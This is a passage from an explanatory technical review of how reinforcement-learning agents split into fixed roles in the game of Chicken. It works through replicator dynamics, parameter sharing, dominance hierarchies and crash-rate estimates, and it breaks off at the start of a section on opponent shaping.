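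Now suppose that player 1 uses a very simple learning rule. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it has just taken by b × reward × (1 − that action's current probability), where b is a small step size. With chance p it yields, and p then rises by b(2 + q)(1 − p) on average. With chance 1 − p it goes straight, and p then falls by b(5q)p on average. Weighting each change by its chance gives an expected change of

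p(1 − p) × b(2 + q) − (1 − p)p × b(5q) = b × p(1 − p)(2 − 4q).

The same reasoning applies to player 2 with p and q exchanged. If one unit of time is 1/b rounds, the two learners on average follow

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 4q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p).

Biologists call these equations replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread when they do better than average. Actual learners deviate from the equations because individual rounds are random, but the deviations shrink with the step size. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (2009) proves for a family of such rules that the learners' path approaches the solution of the equations as b goes to zero. Many deep reinforcement learning agents use policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In a single round of Chicken, the plain version of these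 methods multiplies each equation by another positive factor, which changes the speed of learning but not the direction in which each probability moves.

Both equations stand still at p = q = 1/2, the mixed equilibrium. To see whether learners would stay there, it helps to use the log-odds of yielding, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is 1/2 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Player 1's log-odds change at a rate of 2 − 4q and player 2's at a rate of 2 − 4p. Adding and subtracting these rates gives

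rate of change of the sum = 4(1 − p − q)

rate of change of the difference = 4(p − q).

The sum of the players' probabilities of yielding, p + q, moves towards 1, falling when it is above 1 and rising when it is below. But if player 1 is even slightly more likely to yield than player 2, the gap between their probabilities widens.

The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) uses the term "strict saddle" for a point that attracts learners from some directions and repels them exponentially fast in others. Near this equilibrium in Chicken, the gap between p and q grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

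A small lead can turn into a fixed role. Suppose player 1 starts by yielding 90% of the time and player 2 80%. Both would gain by going straight more often, so both begin to yield less, but player 2 changes faster. By the time player 2 yields only 50% of the time, player 1 still yields 83%. From then on, player 2 goes straight in most rounds, so yielding becomes the better action for player 1. Player 1's chance of yielding climbs back towards 100%, while player 2's falls towards zero.

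Under the equations, two learners that start with exactly the same probability both move to 1/2 and stay there, because neither has a lead that can grow. But any random difference in their early rounds starts the split. A smaller difference delays the split but doesn't prevent it. Learners that start at 51% and 49% reach 90% and 10% after about 4.2 units of time, while learners that start at 50.1% and 49.9% take about 6.5. As they split, the crash rate falls from 25% when both are at 1/2 to 9% at 90% and 10%, and then towards zero.

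The equations also have fixed points where both players always yield or both always go straight, because a learner that never tries an action cannot learn that action's payoff. Neither outcome lasts if the learners experiment at all. For example, if one player always yields, even a small probability that the other goes straight will grow.

A learning rule with additional internal memory might hold the players at the mixed equilibrium. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) finds that in identical two-player, two-action games where both players use the same rule, they can settle at an isolated mixed equilibrium only if part of the rule is itself unstable. Ordinary learners are unlikely to meet this condition, so they will probably move away from the mixed equilibrium, as expected near a saddle point.

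### A bonus for randomness

Many training programs add an entropy bonus, which works against the split by rewarding each agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. A bonus of size α pulls each player's log-odds towards zero at a rate of α times their current value. When both players are near 1/2, the gap between them therefore grows at a rate of 1 − α instead of 1. If α is above 1, the gap shrinks and both players stay at 1/2.

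Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for games in which all players share one reward, in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Above some finite bonus size, every starting point leads to the same joint policy, which does not favour one equivalent convention over another. In their small example game, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Their proof does not cover Chicken, where players' rewards differ, but the calculation above gives a threshold of 1 for the reference payoffs.

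In practice, bonuses are usually far below the threshold. Forkel and colleagues note that earlier work on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, used bonuses of at most 0.1. The comparison is rough because the threshold scales with the size of the payoffs, but a bonus of 0.1 in reference Chicken would slow the split by only about a tenth.

A bonus large enough to prevent unequal roles would also make the agents crash in a quarter of rounds. In shared-reward games, Forkel and colleagues often recover the lost reward by making each agent always choose its most probable action after training. This doesn't help in Chicken, because two agents with the same policy would both yield or both crash, and with the reference payoffs the two actions are equally probable.

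### Two copies of one network

So far each player has had its own parameters. Researchers often use parameter sharing instead, in which all agents run copies of one network that learns from everyone's experience. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) notes a corresponding difference in replicator dynamics, where a single population that plays against itself typically reaches a mixed equilibrium, but two separate populations converge only to pure ones.

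If two copies of one network play a round of Chicken and observe nothing that tells them apart, p always equals q. The two equations become one:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 4p).

Any starting value of p between 0 and 1 now leads to 1/2. The copies crash in 25% of rounds and earn 2.5 each, however long they train. Any difference between the copies would still grow near the saddle point, but no difference can arise.

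This equation assumes that each copy treats the other's behaviour as fixed, although both change together. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) show in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that parameter sharing also treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed when agents have individual rewards. On average, an update is the same as picking one agent at random and improving its reward while the others keep the current policy.

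Vadori and colleagues also prove that such training converges, but their proof covers only games with something like a skill level, which must rise whenever a player finds a better reply to copies of itself. Chicken has none. Going straight is the better reply to copies that yield, and yielding is the better reply to copies that go straight, so each strategy would need a higher skill level than the other. Small updates still lead to 1/2, as the equation shows, but large ones could overshoot and make both copies alternate between yielding too often and crashing too often.

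The 25% figure also depends on training the network on individual rewards. If the network instead maximises the copies' combined reward, each copy's average payoff is 7p − 4p², which is highest at p = 7/8. Crashes then fall to 1.6% and each copy earns about 3.06. This payoff is still below the 3.5 that opposite roles would give, because both copies now yield in 77% of rounds.

Without a cue, no training method can make two copies of a policy reliably choose opposite actions. If each copy independently yields with probability p, they choose opposite actions in 2p(1 − p) of rounds, which is at most half. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Theory of Scene*. When several agents draw independently from the same distribution, the chance that they all pick different options has a ceiling below 1, whatever the distribution.

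In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tested learners in a game that gives two players 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Several standard methods with shared parameters stayed near 0.5, the score of two players who choose at random. Patil and colleagues trace the problem to Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot take on different roles by following deterministic rules.

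### What a role cue changes

The simplest remedy is to tell each copy which player it is. The network can then learn a separate probability of yielding for each player. These probabilities can change independently, so the two-learner equations apply again and one player learns to yield. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that such an indicator lets a single network represent a separate policy for every agent.

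The indicator can also matter in larger environments. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents with one shared network to reach a common goal on a grid. When the network received each agent's ID, results ranged from reliable coordination on small, uncrowded grids to jams on large or crowded ones. Without the IDs, learning became steadier, but the coordinated phase disappeared. The IDs let agents behave differently, which contributed to both coordination and instability.

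A cue can be temporary. Patil and colleagues propose a method in which every agent draws a random number at each step, sees everyone's numbers, and ignores the agents ranked below it. Agents trained this way on the two-player game succeeded every time. Randomness inside each network did not work as a substitute in a combat game based on StarCraft, where the team won no matches when the ranking was replaced with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random.

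In Chicken, whether a cue is permanent or temporary determines how the rewards are divided. A fixed label gives the same agent the better role every round, so that agent earns 5 and the other earns 2. A ranking redrawn each round works like the shared coin and gives each agent 3.5 on average. This difference cannot appear in Patil and colleagues' game because both players always receive the same reward.

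According to *Position* (2026), fixed labels solve the problem when the best assignment of roles never changes. But if the best assignment depends on a state of the world that no single agent can see, fixed roles become outdated and the agents have no way to reassign them. By the paper's calculation, the chance of a collision without any labels approaches 63% as the number of agents grows.

For a label to help, the agents also have to connect it with particular actions. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a language model the task of picking up coloured balls, where an agent could take a ball only if the other did not choose the same one. When the models chose without randomness, the pair never completed the task, even with one copy labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". These agents had no training in the task, so nothing had connected "Leader" with a particular set of balls. Yuan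 and colleagues then prompted the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and their labels. Across all the ball-picking, surveying and household tasks, agents prompted this way had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents prompted to predict each other.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired copies of 13 language models in several games, including one-shot Chicken, and told each copy that its partner was the same model. They scored combined payoffs on a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players act alike and 1 is the highest combined payoff in the table. Most models scored near zero in Chicken, but the two commercially hosted ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well above zero. A positive score does not prove that the copies found opposite roles, because with the reference payoffs, two copies that always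 yield would score (6 − 5)/(7 − 5) = 0.5.

### Two agents crossing a grid

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) looked for such roles in a navigation task. Two agents start at the edges of a 64 × 64 grid, and each has to reach the opposite side. An agent receives a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for each step. In one version the agents approach each other head-on, and in the other their paths cross at right angles.

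Each agent has its own deep Q-network, which takes images of the two agents' positions and the target edge as input. The input also includes the previous few frames, which show which way the other agent is moving. The starting positions are symmetric, and neither agent starts with the right of way.

In both versions, one agent learned to go straight to its target and the other learned to give way. The second agent stepped aside when they met head-on and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed. Reddi and Vinnicombe had thought a symmetric solution more natural, with both agents bearing an equal burden in avoiding each other.

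They attribute the result to which agent reaches its target first. Early in training, one agent happens to get there and collect the reward before the other. It then straightens its route to avoid the penalty for each step. The other agent, still learning, meets a partner that does not move out of the way, so it does best by going around or waiting. The two-learner equations contain the same feedback, but there the lead comes from a slightly higher chance of going straight rather than from learning sooner. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving one agent a head start and checking whether it took the straight path.

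Reddi and Vinnicombe compare the task to hawk–dove, the biologists' version of Chicken. Their payoff table gives the highest reward for going straight to the target unopposed, a lower one for avoiding, and the lowest for colliding. An agent that avoids therefore earns the same whether or not the other agent avoids too. In the notation used earlier, the payoffs are T > R = S > P, whereas Chicken has T > R > S > P. If both agents avoid, one of them takes an unnecessary detour, so the symmetric solution is inefficient, unlike in reference Chicken.

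The paper does not report crash rates, the number of training runs, or how often each agent took the straight path. It derives the payoff table by reasoning rather than measurement. It therefore shows that trained agents can settle into unequal roles, but not how reliably they do so or how often they still collide afterwards.

### Pecking orders among six agents

Rachum and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale and took more measurements. In their game, Chicken Coop, six agents form random pairs in each episode, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. An agent receives 0 if both yield, −2 if only it yields, 5 if only it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. Each agent observes only an index number identifying its opponent.

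The agents train with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Each agent has its own network and updates it after every 512 episodes. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations and never mixed agents from different ones. They count one agent as dominant over another if it goes straight at least 55 percentage points more often when the two meet.

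Agents in Chicken Coop can recognise each other, so each can learn a different response to each opponent. The six agents therefore play 15 two-player games, one for each pair, and the saddle should produce a winner in each. Every pair did form a dominance relationship in the populations that Rachum and colleagues show in detail. An agent that dominates three of its five opponents goes straight against those three and yields to the other two.

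Fifteen relationships with two possible directions each allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different hierarchies. The 300 populations produced 248 of them. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were linear: the top agent dominates everyone, the second dominates everyone except the first, and so on. Most of the 248 hierarchies appeared in only one population, and none appeared in more than three.

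A group of six has 720 possible linear orders. If each population drew one of these at random with equal chances, 300 draws would give about

720 × (1 − (719/720)³⁰⁰) ≈ 245

different orders. The observed 248 is very close, so the ranking of the agents looks arbitrary. If training could reach only half of the 720 orders, the same calculation would give about 204. The count would not detect a mild preference for some orders over others, but it rules out a strong one.

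If each of the 15 relationships went either way independently, only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies, or about 2%, would be linear. In the experiment, 93% of the distinct hierarchies were linear. An agent's relationships with different opponents must therefore be connected. A likely cause is the agent's network, which uses many of the same weights for all five opponents, though Rachum and colleagues did not test this. An agent that starts with a tendency to go straight has an advantage against every opponent, and a habit it learns against one can carry over to the others. Biologists describe a similar pattern in animals, whose chances of winning a contest can rise after a win and fall after a loss.

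To test whether recognition matters, researchers replaced the opponent's index with a random one in some episodes. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from no information to full information. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more alike the two members of a pair behaved and the weaker the hierarchy was.

Agents that cannot recognise each other could still end up unequal. With these payoffs, an agent does better by going straight if fewer than 38% of its opponents do so. A group of six is therefore stable when two agents always go straight and four always yield. Those that go straight earn 2 per round on average, and those that yield earn −0.8. This arrangement is less efficient than a pecking order because the two agents that go straight crash whenever they meet, which happens in one of the 15 pairings. Recognition seems necessary for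 a complete hierarchy, but probably not for unequal roles.

### How a hierarchy outlives its members

In a further experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved some agents from a trained population into a new one and filled the remaining places with untrained agents. They trained the newcomers and compared the relationships among these newcomers with those among the agents they had replaced. Two experienced agents were enough for four newcomers to reproduce the old relationships with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

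The two experienced agents take no part in rounds between newcomers, so they can influence those rounds only indirectly. An experienced agent goes straight against any newcomer whose index number used to belong to a subordinate and yields to any whose number used to belong to a superior. If both experienced agents go straight against a newcomer, it learns to yield and may then yield to other newcomers as well.

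In a linear order, the experienced agents treat two newcomers differently only if at least one experienced agent ranks between the newcomers' positions. With two experienced agents chosen at random, this is true of half the newcomer pairs on average. If newcomers always reproduced the old relationship in those pairs and settled the others at random, average fidelity would be 75%, and the median group would reproduce five of its six relationships, or 83%. The reported 80% fits this account well, which suggests that the experienced agents pass on their own relationships to the newcomers and that the rest of the order follows from the newcomers' habits.

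Rachum and colleagues describe every agent above the bottom as an enforcer, because a subordinate that goes straight against a dominant agent usually gets −10 instead of −2. This punishment is a side effect of the dominant agent's habit of going straight, and the crash lowers its own payoff by 15 points, compared with 8 for the subordinate. If the subordinate went straight more than 38% of the time, the dominant agent would do better by yielding, so a persistent subordinate could in principle overturn the relationship. These agents have no incentive to persist, because every episode lasts one round and none of them accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other learns.

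### How far the results generalise

All of the main results come from PPO with a single set of payoffs, and the number of hierarchies and the proportion that are linear come from one very low learning rate, 0.000002. Rachum and colleagues used one algorithm to keep other factors constant, and they suggest testing others. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, the hierarchies became unstable. Agents held one rank for some time and then moved to another, so inequality at any one moment may partly even out in the long run. The extent depends on how often ranks change and whether the same agents keep returning to the top, but the paper gives no figures for either.

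The two-learner equations help explain part of this picture. They describe learning in the limit of very small steps, where the players are drawn to one of the two opposite-role outcomes and the split is permanent. Larger steps add noise, and a large enough shock can push a pair across the line p = q and reverse their roles. The equations apply to any rule that makes an action more likely when it has a higher payoff than the alternative, so they give no reason to expect PPO to be special. Reddi and Vinnicombe's result with deep Q-learning is consistent with this, but it involves a different task and no counts.

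Rachum and colleagues also compare their simulated populations with hens and mice and find similar patterns. In both the mice and the simulations, for example, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to involve a cycle. However, the researchers chose the learning rate that best matched the mouse data, so the resemblance to mice is weak evidence that the same process produces both.

### A solution or an entrenched inequality?

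Fixed roles prevent crashes without communication or a central authority, and they give a pair the largest possible total under both the reference payoffs and those of Chicken Coop. The roles also don't depend on merit or on a bias built into the game, so every agent has the same chance of a good position before training begins.

In Chicken Coop, one can calculate what each rank earns in a linear hierarchy once all agents keep to their roles. By comparison, each agent would earn −0.77 per round in the mixed equilibrium.

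| Opponents the agent dominates | Share of rounds in which it goes straight | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 |

Five of the six agents do better than they would by randomising, and only the lowest-ranked agent does worse. With two players, half the group does worse. The case for fixed roles is therefore somewhat stronger in a larger group, because most members win some of their pairings.

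The same table also gives a reason to object to linear hierarchies. All hierarchies without crashes give the group the same average, 1.5 per round, but a linear one divides it most unequally. If three agents each dominated three others and the remaining three each dominated two, the payoffs would be 2.2 and 0.8, and nobody would lose points. That arrangement requires cycles of dominance, which the agents rarely learned. The bottom agent also can't improve its position by changing its own behaviour, since going straight against the others would cost it 8 points a round. New agents can inherit the ranks of agents they never met.

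The equal chance at the start is also a limited kind of fairness, like tossing a coin once and applying the result to every round. Tossing again before each round, or taking turns, would give the same total payoff and let every agent share in it.

Nor do learners choose fixed roles because these are efficient. For any payoffs that satisfy T > R > S > P, the first equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(S − P) − ((T − R) + (S − P))q],

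and the mixed equilibrium is again a saddle. Under the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the term in brackets is 1 − 2q, so the players split just as they do in the reference game. But there, opposite roles give a pair a smaller total than mutual yielding. The learners end up with an outcome that is both more unequal and worse for the pair, because each of them gains by going straight as long as the other yields.

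Fixed roles solve the problem of crashing but share the rewards poorly. How much the poor sharing counts against them depends on what else the agents could have learned. In Chicken Coop, the agents saw no common signal and remembered no earlier rounds, so they could not have learned to toss a coin or take turns even if doing so had earned higher rewards.

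## How often do deep learners crash in Chicken?

Two learners that have settled into fixed roles should almost never crash, while agents from separate training runs should crash about a quarter of the time. Both figures are calculated, because few measurements exist. Rachum et al., Reddi and Vinnicombe, and Leibo et al. all trained deep reinforcement learning agents in Chicken or in games that can resemble it, but none published how often both agents went straight at once. Some related experiments narrow the range of plausible crash rates.

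### What the calculations predict

The crash rate is the share of rounds in which both players go straight. It depends on when one measures it and who the partner is, and the rate in one situation is a poor guide to the rate in another. The table gives the crash rate and each player's average payoff in five situations, under three sets of payoffs.

| Situation | Reference payoffs | Reference payoffs, but a crash pays −10 | Chicken Coop payoffs |
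|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents that pick either action at random | 25%; 2.50 | 25%; 0.00 | 25%; −1.75 |
| Training partners with fixed roles | 0%; 3.50 | 0%; 3.50 | 0%; 1.50 |
| Strangers from two such training runs | 25%; 2.50 | 25%; 0.00 | 25%; −1.75 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 25%; 2.50 | 2.0%; 2.86 | 14.8%; −0.77 |
| Copies of one policy trained on their combined reward | 1.6%; 3.06 | 0.1%; 3.02 | 1.3%; 0.17 |

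With the reference payoffs, three of the five situations have a crash rate of 25%, so these payoffs are a poor choice for telling them apart. With the Chicken Coop payoffs, the mixed equilibrium and the meeting of strangers have different crash rates.

### Crashes during training

Learners have to experiment, and some of their experiments end in crashes. A deep Q-learning agent usually picks a random action with a small probability ε. In a two-action game, an agent that has learned to yield therefore still goes straight in ε/2 of rounds, and one that has learned to go straight does so in 1 − ε/2 of them. Together they crash in

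(ε/2)(1 − ε/2)

of rounds. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the course of training. In plain Chicken, that schedule would take the crash rate of a pair with settled roles from 25% to 4.75%.

A crash rate of about 5% at the end of training can thus come entirely from exploration, even if both agents have learned their roles perfectly. Exploration can also lower payoffs considerably. If the payoff for a crash is −10, exploration at ε = 0.1 reduces the pair's average payoff from 3.5 to 2.84, slightly less than players would get in the mixed equilibrium. Researchers should switch exploration off when they test what the agents have learned, and state the value of ε when they test how the agents behave during learning.

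Policy-gradient agents, such as those trained with PPO, have no ε, but they normally sample their actions from a probability distribution. An agent that usually yields but goes straight 2% of the time will crash in about 2% of rounds against a partner that always goes straight.

### When agents from separate runs meet

Suppose every training run of Chicken produces one agent that always goes straight and one that always yields, with each player equally likely to get either role. If player 1 from run A is then paired with player 2 from run B, there is a 1/4 chance that both go straight and crash, a 1/4 chance that both yield, and a 1/2 chance that one goes straight and the other yields. These probabilities do not depend on the payoffs.

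On average, these strangers therefore do no better than untrained agents that act at random. But every untrained pair crashes in about a quarter of its rounds, whereas a quarter of the pairs of trained strangers crash in every round and the rest never crash. Testing only one pair of trained strangers will give a crash rate of either 0% or 100%.

The 25% figure assumes that neither position in the game has an advantage. If player 1 learns to go straight in a share s of runs, agents from different runs who keep their positions crash with probability s(1 − s). At s = 0.9, this is only 9%, because most runs have settled on the same convention. A small built-in asymmetry, such as a shorter path to the goal for player 1, might be enough to cause this. The asymmetry would not reduce crashes if researchers also paired agents regardless of position, since half of all agents would still have learned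 to go straight.

The number of runs matters too. With N runs, of which k made player 1 the one that goes straight, the share of cross-play pairings that crash is

k(N − k) / (N(N − 1)).

If each training run ends with one player always swerving and the other always going straight, pairing the first player from one run with the second player from another will sometimes produce a crash. With three runs, the number used for each method in Melting Pot 2.0, the measured crash rate across all such pairings can only be zero or one third. With ten runs, it is 28% if each player swerves in five runs, and 18% if one swerves in eight and the other in two. Playing more rounds with the same agents does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of training runs.

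Chicken Coop would be well suited to testing the prediction, since Rachum and colleagues never paired agents from different trained populations. If agent 2 from one trained population met agent 5 from another, each would go straight only if it had dominated the agent with the other's number in its own population. Because the rankings look arbitrary, the chance of a crash should again be about 25%. The two would average −1.75 per round, compared with 1.5 for agents in a population that follows its hierarchy.

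### What a costlier crash changes

As the formula for the mixed equilibrium implies, players in that equilibrium crash less often when crashes are worse. In the reference game, their crash rate is 25% when the crash payoff is 0, 2% when it is −10, and 0.04% when it is −100. Their average payoff in the last case is 2.98.

Strangers with fixed roles, by contrast, may not crash any less when the crash payoff gets worse. An agent that always goes straight learned to do so with a partner that gave way, so it hardly ever received the crash payoff late in training, and its policy can be the same however bad that payoff is. As the crash payoff worsens, the strangers' average payoff falls from 2.5 to 0 and then to −22.5.

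The mixed equilibrium therefore suggests that agents can be trusted to avoid the most harmful crashes, whereas cross-play predicts that the harm grows in proportion to the crash penalty. The cross-play prediction is more relevant to independent learners because, as the saddle-point calculation showed, they tend to leave the mixed equilibrium for fixed roles.

The crash payoff does matter if strangers keep learning after they meet. When both agents almost always go straight, the log-odds that each will yield rise at a rate of about S − P under the simple learning rule from the previous section. This rate is 2 with the reference payoffs and 12 if the crash payoff is −10, so the agents begin to yield about six times as fast, though still only after repeated crashes.

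Copies of one policy behave differently again if training rewards them for their combined payoff. If each copy yields with probability p, its average payoff is

p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

When 2R < S + T, this is highest at

p = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P)),

and otherwise the copies should always yield. With the reference payoffs, this gives the 7/8 calculated earlier.

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the same condition for Chicken in a theory of rational players who know they are in identical positions. The paper also considers what happens as the temptation payoff T grows without limit. Players in the mixed equilibrium then go straight almost every time, so they nearly always crash. Under the formula above, p instead approaches 1/2, so the crash rate approaches 25%.

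The formula has only one best value of p, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy, and strangers from different runs would crash no more often than training partners. Under the reference payoffs, this way of training earns 0.44 points per round less than fixed roles with a familiar partner and 0.56 more with a stranger. The result depends on training for the combined reward, since copies trained on their individual rewards move to the mixed equilibrium instead.

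### What the experiments measured

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) gives the clearest result for agents playing their training partners. When two "naive" learners, which ignore each other's learning, played Chicken, one learned always to defect and the other always to cooperate, so they never crashed after training. Small differences in their initial parameters determined which one defected. In this version of the game, the pair would have earned more in total if both had yielded.

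The number of dominance relationships in the Chicken Coop results doesn't show that crashes were rare. If one agent always went straight and its opponent did so 44% of the time, the pair would pass the 55-point threshold that Rachum and colleagues set for dominance, yet they would crash in 44% of rounds, about three times as often as in the mixed equilibrium.

Other evidence suggests that they were. In the populations plotted in the paper, each agent's overall rate of going straight settled near one of several evenly spaced levels, as one would expect if agents almost always went straight against some opponents and almost never against others. The exact crash rate for each pair is the product of the two agents' rates of going straight against each other, because each chooses without seeing the other's move or remembering earlier rounds. The data needed to calculate it must exist.

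In Gathering, a game from earlier deep learning experiments by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples, and an agent hit twice by a rival's beam leaves the map for a while. Leibo and colleagues counted how often agents fired while both were on the map. Agents fired more where apples were scarce, but this average does not show how often both were aggressive at once, so it does not give a crash rate.

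Gathering was also mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself. Mutual aggression was therefore better than being the only peaceful player, whereas in Chicken a crash is worse than yielding alone.

Some settings of the same paper's second game, Wolfpack, did produce Chicken payoffs. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and can earn more by catching it together, so the closest thing to a crash would be both wolves hunting alone. The published measure is the average number of wolves present at a capture, which doesn't show whether both wolves hunted alone or one tried to cooperate.

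*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) compares one-off games with repeated games in which agents' decisions can depend on recent history. Some of its learners weigh gains and losses according to prospect theory, a psychological model of how people make risky choices. The one-off games went as expected, but the results with memory were more complicated. In the last 5,000 steps of repeated Chicken, some policies were pure, while others stayed mixed, with both players' probabilities near 0.8 or near 0.6.

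If these are probabilities of yielding and the players choose independently, the crash rates are 4% and 16%. If they are probabilities of going straight, the rates are 64% and 36%. The first interpretation fits the rewards better. In two of the three settings, pairs of learning agents reduced their losses until their rewards were near zero, which would be hard to explain if they crashed often.

Even the first interpretation does not determine the crash rate, because agents with memory may not choose independently. Two agents that each go straight in 20% of rounds could do so in different rounds and never crash, or in the same rounds and crash 20% of the time. Multiplying their average probabilities would give 4% in both cases.

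### Crashes that come from the layout

Fixed roles prevent crashes only if an agent can choose a suitable role for each opponent. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that cannot do this in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*. They placed 10,000 agents on a lattice, where each agent chose one action per step and played it against all its nearest neighbours. The agents stored their action values in tables instead of neural networks. Each agent remembered its own last move and how many neighbours had cooperated, which in this game means yielding.

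The payoffs were R = 1, S = 1 − b, T = 1 + b and P = 0, with b between 0 and 1. As b rises toward 1, going straight against a player who yields becomes more attractive, and yielding to one who goes straight becomes hardly better than crashing.

The agents formed patches in which each tended to do the opposite of its neighbours. When each agent had four neighbours, their actions could alternate like the colours on a chessboard, so that no agents within a patch crashed. On a triangular lattice, agents form groups of three who are all neighbours of each other, so at least two of the three must both yield or both go straight.

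The average behaviour in these patches is enough for a lower bound on crashes. Let a be the share of moves that go straight, c the share of pairings that crash, and y the share in which both yield. If every agent has the same number of partners, then

c − y = 2a − 1.

On the triangular lattice, Ding and colleagues found that when b was low, some patches had two yielders for every agent that went straight, and when b was high, some had two agents going straight for every yielder. In the high-b patches, the share of agents going straight, a, is 2/3, so at least a third of pairings crash. On a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours, some patches had three agents going straight for every yielder, so at least half of the pairings in those patches crash.

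These agents are not making a mistake that further training would correct. If half of an agent's neighbours yield, its average payoff per neighbour is 1 − b/2 for yielding and (1 + b)/2 for going straight, so going straight has the higher payoff once b exceeds 1/2. This agrees with the triangular simulation at b = 0.52, where both kinds of patch coexisted.

Crash rates of a third or a half are far higher than expected for two settled partners or for a Chicken Coop population that keeps to its hierarchy.

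The table collects the evidence. The first three rows are deep learning experiments.

| Experiment | Learner | Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | What agents see or remember | Scale | Evidence on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachum and colleagues | PPO | 0, −2, 5, −10 | The opponent's index, no earlier rounds | 300 populations of six | No rate published; strong dominance suggests few |
| Reddi and Vinnicombe | Deep Q-networks | Grid crossing with a large collision penalty | Images of the last few frames | Two agents, number of runs not given | No rate published; the final routes avoid collision |
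| Leibo and colleagues, Wolfpack | Deep Q-networks | Estimated from play; Chicken in some settings | The agent's view of the map | Two agents | No rate published; average wolves per capture only |
| *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* | Naive learners | Mutual yielding has the highest total | Can predict the opponent's move | Two agents | Zero after training, implied by fixed roles |
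| *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* | Learners, some with prospect-theory preferences | Chicken | Recent history | Last 5,000 steps | Zero for opposite pure roles; 4% or 16% for mixed policies, if the probabilities refer to yielding and choices are independent |
| Ding and colleagues | Q-learning with tables | 1, 1 − b, 1 + b, 0 | Own last move and number of yielding neighbours | 10,000 agents on a lattice | At least 33% or 50% in some patches, none in a perfect chessboard pattern |

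### Why average rewards rarely give the crash rate

Most experiments publish average rewards, but these usually can't be converted into a crash rate. If o is the share of rounds in which exactly one player yields, the average payoff per player is

m = yR + o(S + T)/2 + cP.

The shares of the three outcomes add up to 1, so the average payoff gives one equation for two unknowns. In the reference game, an average payoff of 2.5 could mean that players crash in 17% of rounds and both yield in the rest, or that they crash in 29% and only one yields in the rest.

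The range of possible crash rates is narrower when the crash payoff is very low, because crashes then account for most of the lost reward. With a crash payoff of −100, an average payoff of 2 implies a crash rate between 0.97% and 1.45%.

The one exception is when 2R = S + T exactly. Mutual yielding and opposite roles then give the same average payoff, so only crashes can lower it. Ding and colleagues use payoffs with this property, so the crash rate in their game is 1 − m. However, their main measure is the average frequency of cooperation, which on its own gives only a bound on the crash rate.

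Reporting both averages would solve the problem in most versions of Chicken. With the reference payoffs, the two equations combine to give

c = (3 + a − m)/4.

For example, if agents go straight in half their moves and average 3.3 points, they crash in 5% of rounds. The method works for any payoffs except those where R + P = S + T, and it doesn't require the agents to choose independently.

Estimating how often agents crash from their payoffs requires the average payoff per round, but many papers publish totals for whole episodes, which also depend on how many rounds the agents complete. Averages over several pairs also don't show whether all of them crash occasionally or a few crash constantly. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to publish the frequencies of all four outcomes for each pair, with exploration switched off, both for agents that trained together and for agents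 that didn't.

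## What happens when an agent learns to steer the other's learning?

When two ordinary learners play Chicken, small differences at the start determine which one ends up yielding. An agent can improve its chances of getting the other to yield if its learning rule accounts for how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and much of the work on it has aimed at cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, an agent trained this way usually gets an ordinary learner to yield, but two such agents often crash in most of their rounds.

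### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known shaping method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. To see how it works, let p and q again be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 yield. With the reference payoffs, their average payoffs are

V₁ = 2p + 5q − 4pq

V₂ = 2q + 5p − 4pq.

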